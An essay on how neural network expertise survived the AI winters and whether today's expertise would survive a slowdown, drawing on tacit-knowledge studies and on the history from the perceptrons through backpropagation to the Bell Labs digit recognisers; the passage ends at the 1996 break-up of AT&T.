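# How neural network expertise survived the AI winter, and whether today's would survive a slowdown

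## What research expertise consists of and how it can be lost

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many simple units. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, but for long periods between 1969 and 2012, most AI researchers thought the approach was unpromising. Funders put their money elsewhere, and only a small number of people and laboratories kept the skill of making such networks work. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall, either for AI as a whole or for one approach to it. Other branches of AI did well during some of the neural network winters.

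Much of what the remaining researchers knew was in print. If all of it had been, their number would hardly have mattered, because a newcomer could have learned the subject from a library in any later year. The history therefore depends on how much of the skill is unpublished, and so does the effect that a slowdown in AI progress would have on today's far larger body of expertise.

### Neural networks and the choices in training them

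Each unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In symbols, the output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Designers arrange the units in layers. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last one gives the answer, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. The network stores what it has learned in the values of its weights and constants.

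Training usually starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are worthless. The training program compares each answer with the correct one and measures the difference as a single number, the error E. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to that error. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, and a single backward sweep gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight in the network. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, replacing w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It repeats this process many thousands or millions of times.

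The training procedure does not specify the learning rate, the number of layers, the range of the starting weights, the scaling of the data or when to stop, so the researcher has to choose them, and the choices interact. If the learning rate is too high, the error swings about or grows without limit, and if it is too low, training takes impractically long. If all the weights start at the same value, the units within a layer receive the same corrections and stay identical. Failures can also be hard to diagnose, because a network with a mistake in its code will often still train, but less well than it should. The researcher then has to judge whether the fault lies in the code, the data, the settings or the idea itself.

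### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The two formulas above are explicit knowledge, which anyone can copy without help. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, or cannot, and that they pass on mainly by working together. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is the cyclist who stays upright with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it is done. His example of medical diagnosis is closer to research. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is of no use to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. In Polanyi's account, experts attend to the whole and only rely on the parts, so they have difficulty listing the parts for somebody else. He acknowledged that study can identify some of the parts,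 as motion studies do for athletes, so some tacit knowledge can become explicit.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at a far higher pressure than earlier ones. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. It was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. People twice tried to learn from an intermediary who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and they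 failed both times.

Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

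Collins admitted that he had picked a favourable case. The field was so new that nobody had learned its techniques as a student, and the work involved apparatus, where skill is easy to see. He also accepted that some laboratory might reinvent the laser unaided.

A later case shows more closely what researchers learn by working side by side. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that vibrating sapphire crystals lose their energy extraordinarily slowly. They measured this by the quality factor, which they put as high as 4 × 10⁸, while Western groups had never got above about 5 × 10⁷. In June 1999 a Glasgow group passed 10⁸, after exchanges of visits and a final week of some ninety hours at the bench with a Russian colleague. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) recounts that the thread holding the crystal needed a trace of grease,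 which the visitor applied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose. The Russians had already mentioned a fatty film in a book, but the book could not convey how much grease to use. The Glasgow physicists thought the main lesson was patience. They had been inclined to accept a reading after a morning of identical results, whereas the visitor would go on varying the set-up for days. One of them then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. An Australian group reported getting there independently, so contact was the usual route but not the only one.

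Collins later separated three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping a secret, or the expert doesn't realise the learner needs telling. People can put this knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time, and Collins now places much of what the laser builders knew in this category. Somatic knowledge is what bodies can do, like balancing on a bicycle, and science could in principle spell it out too. Collective knowledge exists only in the practice of a community. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the society that eats the bread judges how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins does not foresee anyone being able to write this kind of knowledge down.

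The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner because each has to be learned by spending time with someone who already has it. A downturn affects them differently. A laboratory can save relational knowledge by writing it down before its people leave, but collective knowledge disappears when the community stops practising, even if the notes are good.

### How much of machine learning is on paper

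Machine learning ought to depend less on personal contact than laser building does, because the apparatus is software and a researcher can hand over an exact copy. The evidence broadly supports this. No one in Collins's study succeeded in building a laser from papers alone. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code, and reproduced 162 of them, or 63.5%.

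Within that average, Raff reproduced 85% of the results when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on a programme at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Pineau and colleagues caution that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to reply. They also note that other groups reproduced two celebrated systems, the Go-playing AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months of their release. But those groups worked in a busy field, and Raff was himself a practising machine learning researcher who already knew the field's ordinary habits. These results therefore don't show how well an outsider could reproduce the same papers after the community had gone.

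The details missing from a paper are often mundane. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, count as tacit any decision that a reader cannot settle from the paper alone but could settle with more information. Some decisions become clear from the code of the papers it cites. Others, such as the training schedule or the handling of numbers too large or small for the computer, emerge only from running the program and observing the results. Conventions for preparing data show up only across many implementations. Li and colleagues borrow Collins's three names for these groups but broaden their meanings, so that "somatic" no longer has anything to do with a body and "collective" covers habits that software can infer from enough examples. If software can infer these habits, an archive of code preserves part of a community's practice. Their AI system came within about 10%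 of the performance of the official versions on average, over 40 test papers, but it relied on a code archive that a working community had filled.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one specified result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where there was no code. Each group contained different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole drop, and the agents did not include the strongest models available. Failed runs used on average 29% of the computing time allowed, and the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The Glasgow physicists had a similar problem, which they needed a visitor to correct.

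### Where a field keeps its expertise

A field's expertise sits in individual people, teams that work together, documents and code, and the training of successors. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Memory*, similarly asks where the knowledge that firms gain from production ends up and how that affects their performance. For a research field in a downturn, the location matters because expertise can be lost from one of these places while surviving in another.

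People carry the judgement described above. When grants run out, some of them move to other subjects or to industry, and they keep the skill for a time. Former colleagues can still phone them, which is how several laboratories got their lasers working.

A research team has expertise that no single member has, such as a shared sense of who knows what and whose hunches to trust on which problem. This expertise can be lost through dispersal, even if every member still has a job in science. Dispersal happens when members of a skilled group move into other work and stop practising together and training successors.

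Documents and code cost little to keep and will survive nearly any budget cut. But they are useful only if people still know how to use them and machines can still run the code. In the test by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents had to resolve conflicts between software versions for papers only about a year old, and there would be many more conflicts after a decade.

New researchers learn by imitating experienced ones. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi describes apprentices picking up rules that are "not explicitly known to the master himself". Students quickly notice which subjects lead to jobs, so a downturn probably reduces the number of new researchers early.

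A field can therefore lose expertise in three ways, which call for different remedies. The first is people leaving, which is quick and visible. An employer with money can partly reverse this by hiring them back while their skills are fresh.

Researchers can also stay in the field but get out of practice. They may keep their posts, teach and read the journals, yet no longer have the machines or assistants to run serious experiments, and staff lists will not show the change. How quickly they lose a skill must depend on the skill. Collins compares the sapphire measurement to golf rather than to riding a bicycle, because it stays difficult after the first success. Training neural networks also seems more like golf, since the hardware and software change every few years.

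Finally, newcomers may stop learning the trade. That loss can stay hidden for decades, because the existing staff carry on until they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a restart after such a break would partly be reinvention. Polanyi went further about mathematics, writing in 1958 that its community of universities, journals and meetings is "highly vulnerable and, once broken, impossible to restore" (quoted in nLab's *Michael Polanyi*). "Impossible" seems too strong for an experimental technique, given the Australian sapphire result. People can recover a lost method, but they must redo much of the original work.

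### Plateau, overhang and resumption

A plateau is a lasting slowdown in the progress of AI capabilities from any cause, such as a shortage of money, known methods that stop yielding gains, or a limit imposed by governments. Resumption is the return to fast progress after a plateau. No plateau is under way in December 2026, so any account of its effects is hypothetical.

The speed of that return depends partly on overhang, meaning inputs that build up unused during the slowdown and that researchers could exploit quickly afterward. The usual example is computing power. Chip makers have other customers, so chips may keep getting better and cheaper while AI research stalls. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two years, then after a ten-year plateau a laboratory could buy 32 times as much for the same money, and might try at once what it would otherwise have approached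 in stages.

That reasoning depends on the assumption that somebody still knows how to use the machines, but skill could grow along with the hardware, hold steady or decay. The forgetting rate is the share of accumulated experience that an organisation or field loses in a given time without practice. At 3% a year, a field would keep about 74% of its experience after ten years. At 10%, it would keep about 35%. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much a field's remaining experience depends on the forgetting rate, which enthusiasts for overhang seldom mention.

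Research expertise could grow, hold steady or decay during a slowdown. It could grow because researchers would have time to work out why their methods succeed and could write down what they learn. It could hold steady if a small group kept practising and taking students, as the researchers who kept neural networks alive did. It would decay if researchers dispersed. The four stores of expertise could also change in different directions. For example, papers and code for small experiments could accumulate throughout a plateau while the ability to manage the largest training runs faded because nobody was paying for them.

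## The first dispersal, 1969 to 1986

Three American groups did much of the early work on neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt led the one at Cornell, Bernard Widrow the one at Stanford, and Charles Rosen the one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The Stanford and SRI groups gave up the subject in the mid-1960s, and the Cornell group lost its leader when Rosenblatt died in 1971. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs what happened, largely from interviews in the United States in 1989. Neural networks were back in fashion by then, which may have affected what people remembered about leaving or staying.

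### The problem that stopped the three groups

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark I Perceptron, took images from a 400-pixel camera and passed them through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Each unit fired when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights would learn any classification it could represent.

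A single unit could not compute some very simple classifications. A unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes "and" if both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5. But no choice of weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ gives "exclusive or", for which the unit must fire when exactly one input is 1. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Their sum is then also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

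An extra unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty, because it can detect when both inputs are on and suppress the output. Researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a review and reported that nobody had a general method for training the intermediate units. The learning rules of the time compared a unit's output with the correct one, and nobody could say what the correct output was for an intermediate unit.

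Widrow's group worked for years on how to train networks with two adjustable layers. Its machine, the Madaline, had an adjustable first layer and a fixed second one. When both layers were adjustable, Widrow tried changing whichever first-layer units needed the least change to correct the answer, and altered the second layer only if that failed. This procedure worked in an experiment with three units feeding a fourth, but it was not guaranteed to work. Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule.

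Meanwhile the group's method for training a single unit, the least mean squares (LMS) algorithm, was very successful outside neural networks. Widrow and a student, Marcian Hoff, had devised it in 1959. In an antenna, it automatically reduced sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines, and eventually even the cheapest modems contained what Widrow described as a neural network with one neuron. Hoff left and later became known for inventing the microprocessor, and Widrow's group turned to signal processing.

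The SRI group met the same obstacle with its machine, Minos, just as funding was running out. Rosen remembered that each small advance was getting harder and no longer seemed worth the effort. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit rules and representations instead of trained networks. They then proposed a mobile robot, Shakey, to ARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Rosen said it took eighteen months to two years to sell the project, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

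Both groups broke up, though not for lack of work. Their members had good careers and took their general skills with them, but the breakups still dispersed their expertise in neural networks.

Rosenblatt carried on. His last perceptron project, Tobermory, filled a large room at Cornell, and he meant it to see, hear and speak. He was also testing whether memories could pass between rats and looking for ways to detect planets around other stars. His main sponsor was the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, who handled AI funding there, told Olazaran that ONR had grants of $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale because he was not offering a large practical benefit.

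Richard O'Brien, a senior colleague at Cornell, gave a different account in a memorial tribute, saying that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until the Mansfield Amendment, which required research under the Pentagon's 1970 budget to have a direct military use. He and Denicoff may have been counting money for different projects, since Rosenblatt had several. They also disagreed about timing, as Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to raise larger sums well before 1969. Growth in American science funding had in fact slowed from about 1965. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

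### The dispute over *Perceptrons*

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a colleague at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks with one adjustable layer can compute. They showed, for instance, that a small perceptron can tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is a single connected piece. They were also pessimistic about networks with more adjustable layers, but had no comparable theorems about them.

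Many people have blamed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* for ending the first wave, and for a time Minsky seemed happy to agree. In a 1981 magazine profile he said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, a neural network researcher who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered political hostility from both men and accused them of drawing conclusions about a whole field from one line of work.

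Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the research, along with a concern that neural networks were using up money and effort. But he said that most of the motivation was a wish to know which tasks suit which machines. He pointed out that more than half of *Perceptrons* reports things that perceptrons can do, and he blamed the way AI researchers read the book on their habit of wanting a single verdict on each kind of mechanism. By 1988 the revival was well under way, and Olazaran suspects that Papert and Minsky then had an interest in playing down their part.

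The groups at Stanford and SRI had left neural network research three or four years before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, so the dates do not support the popular account that the book drove researchers away. Members of both groups gave the difficulty of training multilayer networks as a main reason for leaving, and Nils Nilsson of SRI gave the same reason in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. Bernard Widrow of Stanford thought the book's theorems were largely irrelevant because they concerned machines much simpler than those his group had been studying.

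Minsky's influence began before 1969. He had published much of his criticism of neural networks in 1961, and he consulted occasionally for SRI before it changed direction. Symbolic AI also had better equipment. It ran on digital computers, which were improving rapidly, and laboratories with ARPA money had most of the access to them. The early neural network machines were partly analogue, and analogue technology was losing ground by 1965.

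Olazaran concludes that the crisis of the mid-1960s came first, and that the book then led people to treat the setback as final. This account fits the evidence best, and it suggests that the training problem drove out researchers already in the field, while the book discouraged those who might have replaced them. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary handhold for the final structure, and that the potential of larger perceptrons was mostly unexplored. Hardly anyone was left to explore it, and Minsky himself said in 1981 that he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. By the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks, so a computer science student could earn a degree without hearing of them.

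### Work in other disciplines and countries

Olazaran names twelve people who worked on neural networks or something similar in the 1970s, and says the list is incomplete. Grossberg, James Anderson, Leon Cooper, Jack Cowan and Michael Arbib were in the United States. Five more were in Europe, including Teuvo Kohonen, David Willshaw, Christoph von der Malsburg and Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the field's revival. Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima were in Japan.

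Most of this work belonged to psychology or the study of the brain. Anderson, Kohonen and Willshaw built models of associative memory, which retrieve a pattern from its content instead of from an address. Willshaw and von der Malsburg modelled how nerve fibres arrange themselves into orderly maps, and their idea later inspired Kohonen's algorithm for learning without being given correct answers. Grossberg also studied this kind of learning. These scientists could justify their work as research on the brain, whatever AI researchers thought of neural networks as a way to build machines.

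Europe was relatively strong partly because of this connection with biology. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill wrote a report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council that led to cuts, mainly in robotics. But he treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the three main areas of the subject, on much the same footing as symbolic AI. In the United States, symbolic AI had far fewer rivals. Neural network research also survived in engineering schools, because many researchers there had always seen their subject as pattern recognition and did not much care what counted as AI.

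Neural network research survived as a set of separate projects. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego who took up the subject later, told Olazaran that these researchers had been working "pretty much in isolation" and that hardly anyone in AI, psychology or engineering noticed them. They mostly studied memory and self-organisation, so few of them were working on the problem that Widrow and Rosen had failed to solve.

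### The repeated discovery of backpropagation

Backpropagation can train the connections to intermediate units as well as those to the output units. Rosenblatt had come close to it in a 1962 book, where he described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that used rules of thumb to guess the previous layer's errors from the errors at the output. The procedure was unstable unless the first layer learned much more slowly than the second, according to the online history *Backstory of backpropagation*.

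He was using units that jump from 0 to 1. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves the output of such a unit unchanged, so the slope of the error is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. A unit with a smooth, S-shaped response avoids this. If s is the weighted sum of its inputs, its output is o = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏˢ), where the positive constant k sets the steepness. The slope of this curve is k·o(1 − o), which is always above zero and is largest at o = 0.5. The chain rule can carry the error back through any number of layers of these units.

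Widrow later thought that the first generation had missed backpropagation largely because it worked almost exclusively with all-or-nothing units. But *Backstory of backpropagation* points out that Rosenblatt's book also has a section on perceptrons with continuous responses, and offers bad luck as its first guess at an explanation.

The mathematics was already in use in other fields. In the 1960s, control engineers worked backwards from the end of a flight to calculate how a small early change in steering would alter the outcome. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general method, with computer code, in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the thesis did not refer to neural networks.

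Paul Werbos did have neural networks in mind. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 because his thesis committee had told him to consult somebody reputable. Werbos told Olazaran that he presented it as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky called it unpromising. Minsky brought up the meeting unprompted in his own interview. He still thought the idea was trivial. He said the method learned slowly and that, in his experience, such methods usually got stuck before reaching the best solution.

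In 1972 Werbos wrote a twenty-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron. A Harvard scientist agreed that the method would work but thought it too slight for a doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch then suggested a different application, and Werbos used the method in his 1974 thesis to forecast nationalism and social communications. The thesis included only a few remarks on neural networks.

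Werbos tried again in 1981 with a conference paper that *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* treats as the first application of efficient backpropagation specific to neural networks. He also proposed a project to Charles Smith, the mathematician he was working under at MIT. Smith thought the idea could work, according to Werbos, but would not back a civil servant to pursue it. Smith then moved to the System Development Foundation in California and helped finance Rumelhart's group. Werbos believes the idea reached that group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this, saying he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing, and Olazaran does not decide between the two accounts.

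Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation in 1982, and David Parker in the United States had a similar scheme at about the same time. Parker and Yann LeCun, then in France, each published a version in 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published theirs in 1986, and it was the one that spread. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), they learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery, and Werbos's work was overlooked until Parker came across it. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton confirmed that many people invented the method before 1986.

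None of the three groups of the 1960s had backpropagation, so their dispersal could not have destroyed it. Neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos came from any of these groups. So many independent discoveries suggest that somebody was bound to find the method eventually.

Dispersal removed the people who would have recognised what Werbos's method was for. Widrow's and Rosen's groups had spent years on the problem that Werbos says he could solve, but by 1971 they were building antennas and robots. When his committee demanded a reputable opinion, he went to the field's best-known critic. Had one of those groups still been working on the problem, the method might have caught on around 1972 instead of 1986, so dispersal delayed it by roughly fourteen years at most.

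The real figure could be much smaller, because computers improved greatly in those years. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation. Papert disagreed, writing that the demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". In one of them, a small network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs, which requires very little computation. Such a small result probably wouldn't have won anyone over in 1972. Papert told Olazaran that an earlier discovery would have made no difference, because nobody was paying attention to the field.

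Some of the first wave's knowledge came back into use. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams derived their backpropagation procedure as a generalisation of the LMS rule, which engineers had been using in telephone equipment all along. When interest returned in the late 1980s, neural network researchers also rediscovered Widrow, who became a leading member of the new community.

### The La Jolla meeting and the new community

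In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting at the University of California, San Diego, in La Jolla. Anderson told Olazaran that the aim was to informally bring together people who had been doing similar things without being in touch. Hinton and Anderson edited a book of the papers, published in 1981. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist who took part, recalled that the San Diego hosts had been a little reluctant to invite him because his earlier work was so conventional.

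In 1981, Rumelhart and others at San Diego formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group, named for computation by many simple units at once. It grew to sixteen members from psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and computing, including Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Only some of them had worked on neural networks through the 1970s, so the revival also depended on researchers who had switched from other approaches. Rumelhart, James McClelland and Donald Norman had been working within the symbolic approach, and were dissatisfied with how poorly it explained everyday abilities such as coping with incomplete or mistaken information.

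In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the National Science Foundation and, once again, the Office of Naval Research funded work by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton on models of human thought, according to *From Brain to Machine*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Because the agencies were funding psychology, they did not have to believe that neural networks were a good way to build intelligent machines.

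From 1981 to 1984, members of the group and a few outsiders also met about once a year. Feldman described these meetings as "very tough but intellectually supportive". He thought the connectionist movement, whose members tried to build or explain intelligence with networks of simple units, had formed more there than at La Jolla. In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, a network whose intermediate units could learn. According to Olazaran, it encouraged others to look for ways to train other designs. The group's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* followed in 1986, with a chapter on backpropagation.

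The field still needed students. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Hinton was teaching, held the first Connectionist Models Summer School in the summer of 1986 and a second in 1988. LeCun came to the first from France. Throughout the 1970s, anyone who wanted to learn to train neural networks had to persuade one of a few scattered researchers to take them on. At the summer schools, graduate students from different universities could learn from several of those researchers at once and get to know one another.

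## Boom, decline and the laboratories that carried on, 1986 to 2003

In 1986, the year of the backpropagation paper and the first connectionist summer school, AI conferences drew crowds they did not match again until the early 2010s. The main attraction was expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The market for them collapsed over the next few years. Neural networks grew more popular during that collapse and lost favour only in the mid-1990s, for different reasons. The two downturns, often treated as a single AI winter, affected different groups of researchers.

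### The collapse of expert systems

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers as if-then rules, tested the rules on cases and went back to the specialist whenever the program got one wrong. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts were needed to fill a customer's order for a computer from the manufacturer DEC. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. The column also describes a 1984 job market in which a few months of AI experience could get somebody well-paid work.

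That year Drew McDermott of Yale told the main American AI conference that the boom could end in disaster. In his worst case, the start-ups would fail, the government would lose interest, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. Much of this came true. At the end of 1987 DARPA (formerly ARPA) abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving vehicle, and it later moved its computing money towards high-performance machines for numerical work.

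Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Few other companies could afford that, because a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. This shortage helped to end the boom, and the decline that followed dispersed the existing specialists.

In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) traced what became of thirteen AI companies from the 1980s. Three had gone bankrupt. Two of these, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., had made expensive computers for running LISP, and cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Most of the others survived in some form and sold similar technology under other names. Neuron Data and the successor to AICorp sold software for business rules, Applied Expert Systems had moved into managing computer networks, and Inference sold online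 customer service. Haigh likewise found that companies rebranded rule-based programs as "business logic" in the 1990s, and that the same approach became central to network security.

Phillips followed companies, not their employees, so the evidence on where the staff went is indirect. A few cases are known. Ramanathan Guha, who had helped lead a long project to encode common sense, went to the internet company Netscape. Sanjiv Sidhu left the AI laboratory at Texas Instruments and in 1988 founded i2 Technologies, which sold planning software to manufacturers. People like these probably kept using much of what they knew, but they were no longer training AI researchers.

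Universities changed more slowly. Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established AI professors left for other subjects. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999.

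Conference attendance is a poor measure of research expertise. By 1984 the main American conference was starting to feel like a trade show, so some of the people who later stopped coming must have been salesmen and their customers. The slump may also have been partly a British and American phenomenon. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### How neural networks lost favour

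Neural network researchers had their own conference from 1987, Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS. They also had their own commercial boom, which Johnson described in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S.* By 1994, two of the seven members of the AI group at the University of Manchester worked on neural networks, and the group's professor counted neural networks as the most recent of perhaps three successes in all of AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which became the standard AI textbook, had one chapter on them out of 27.

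But by then rival methods, the most important of which was the support vector machine, were doing as well or better on many problems. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, added that these methods were "easier for a novice to apply".

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ = +1 or −1, and the boundary is w·x + b = 0. Training finds the w and b that minimize ½‖w‖² while keeping yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest ‖w‖ gives the widest gap. Practical versions let some examples fall on the wrong side, with a penalty that the user sets.

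This problem is convex, so the quantity to be minimised forms a single bowl. Any method that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom, wherever it starts. A neural network's error has many separate hollows, and training may settle in a poor one.

The calculation uses the examples only in pairs, through the products xᵢ·xⱼ. The user can let the boundary curve around the data by replacing this product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, such as exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²). The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so a thousand examples give a million pairs and a million examples give a trillion. This made the method awkward for very large datasets, but few researchers in the 1990s had datasets that large.

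Anyone who ran a support vector machine on the same data with the same few settings would get the same answer. Neural networks required the many interacting choices described earlier, and a newcomer who made them badly might conclude that the method didn't work. Support vector machines needed less tacit knowledge, so a student could get good results without a mentor.

Researchers often had good reason to choose support vector machines over neural networks, especially when they had few training images. Yann LeCun's networks always had the best results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but support vector machines came very close, according to Intel's *The Oral History of AI*, which is based on an interview with LeCun. In a podcast interview that Deep Dojo quotes, LeCun said that his kind of network did much worse than conventional systems on vision datasets with only a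 few thousand training images. It learned those images perfectly but failed on new ones.

They also made that choice a rule for judging other people's papers. For *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival of neural networks. One remembered reviewers objecting year after year that the networks were "not convex". Another admitted that people in his laboratory had not wanted to eat with LeCun when he visited. Cardon and colleagues date the worst period from 1995 to 2007, when institutional support was rare and conferences rejected neural network papers. The interviewees were speaking in 2018, after neural networks had succeeded, and may have exaggerated past rejection. The account of lunch with LeCun is less open to that doubt, because it comes from a member of the laboratory that avoided him.

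### Digit recognition at Bell Labs

The strongest industrial group was at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* dates its founding to 1984, while LeCun dates it to 1985. AT&T had just given up its local telephone companies under a settlement with the American government, in return for the right to sell computers. Robert Lucky, a Bell Labs executive, later said that losing the local companies' fees had pushed the laboratory away from fundamental research. The neural network group was therefore under pressure to find uses for its work almost from the start.

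The group chose handwritten digits. The US Postal Service supplied thousands of images of ZIP codes from envelopes, and its contractors and two university researchers worked out how to split the codes into single digits. The group's first system, in 1988, misread 6% of the digits. LeCun joined that year and used backpropagation to train a network that misread 5%. By 1990 an improved version, trained and tested on 9,298 digits from the post office in Buffalo, New York, had an error rate of 3.4%. The group estimated the human error rate at about 2.5%.

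LeCun designed a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. The group also built its own chips, including ANNA, which had 4,096 weights and could process a thousand characters a second. A university department in 1990 would have struggled to provide the data and chip designers, and even more to find customers.

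AT&T then bought NCR, which made cheque-sorting machines for banks, and the group helped build a system that read the amounts on cheques. It could read about half of them and passed the rest to human operators. According to posts by LeCun preserved in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, it was first used in 1994, in the cash machines of a French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, and banks began using the full system in 1995. Haigh says it reached NCR's commercial machines in 1996. By the early 2000s it was reading between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to LeCun's professional biography.

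### The break-up of the Bell Labs group

In 1996 AT&T split into three companies and divided the people who had built the cheque reader among them. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the product team went to NCR, and the engineers went to Lucent, which also got most of Bell Labs. The lawyers gave the patents on convolutional networks to NCR because it was selling the machines, although according to LeCun nobody there knew what a convolutional network was.

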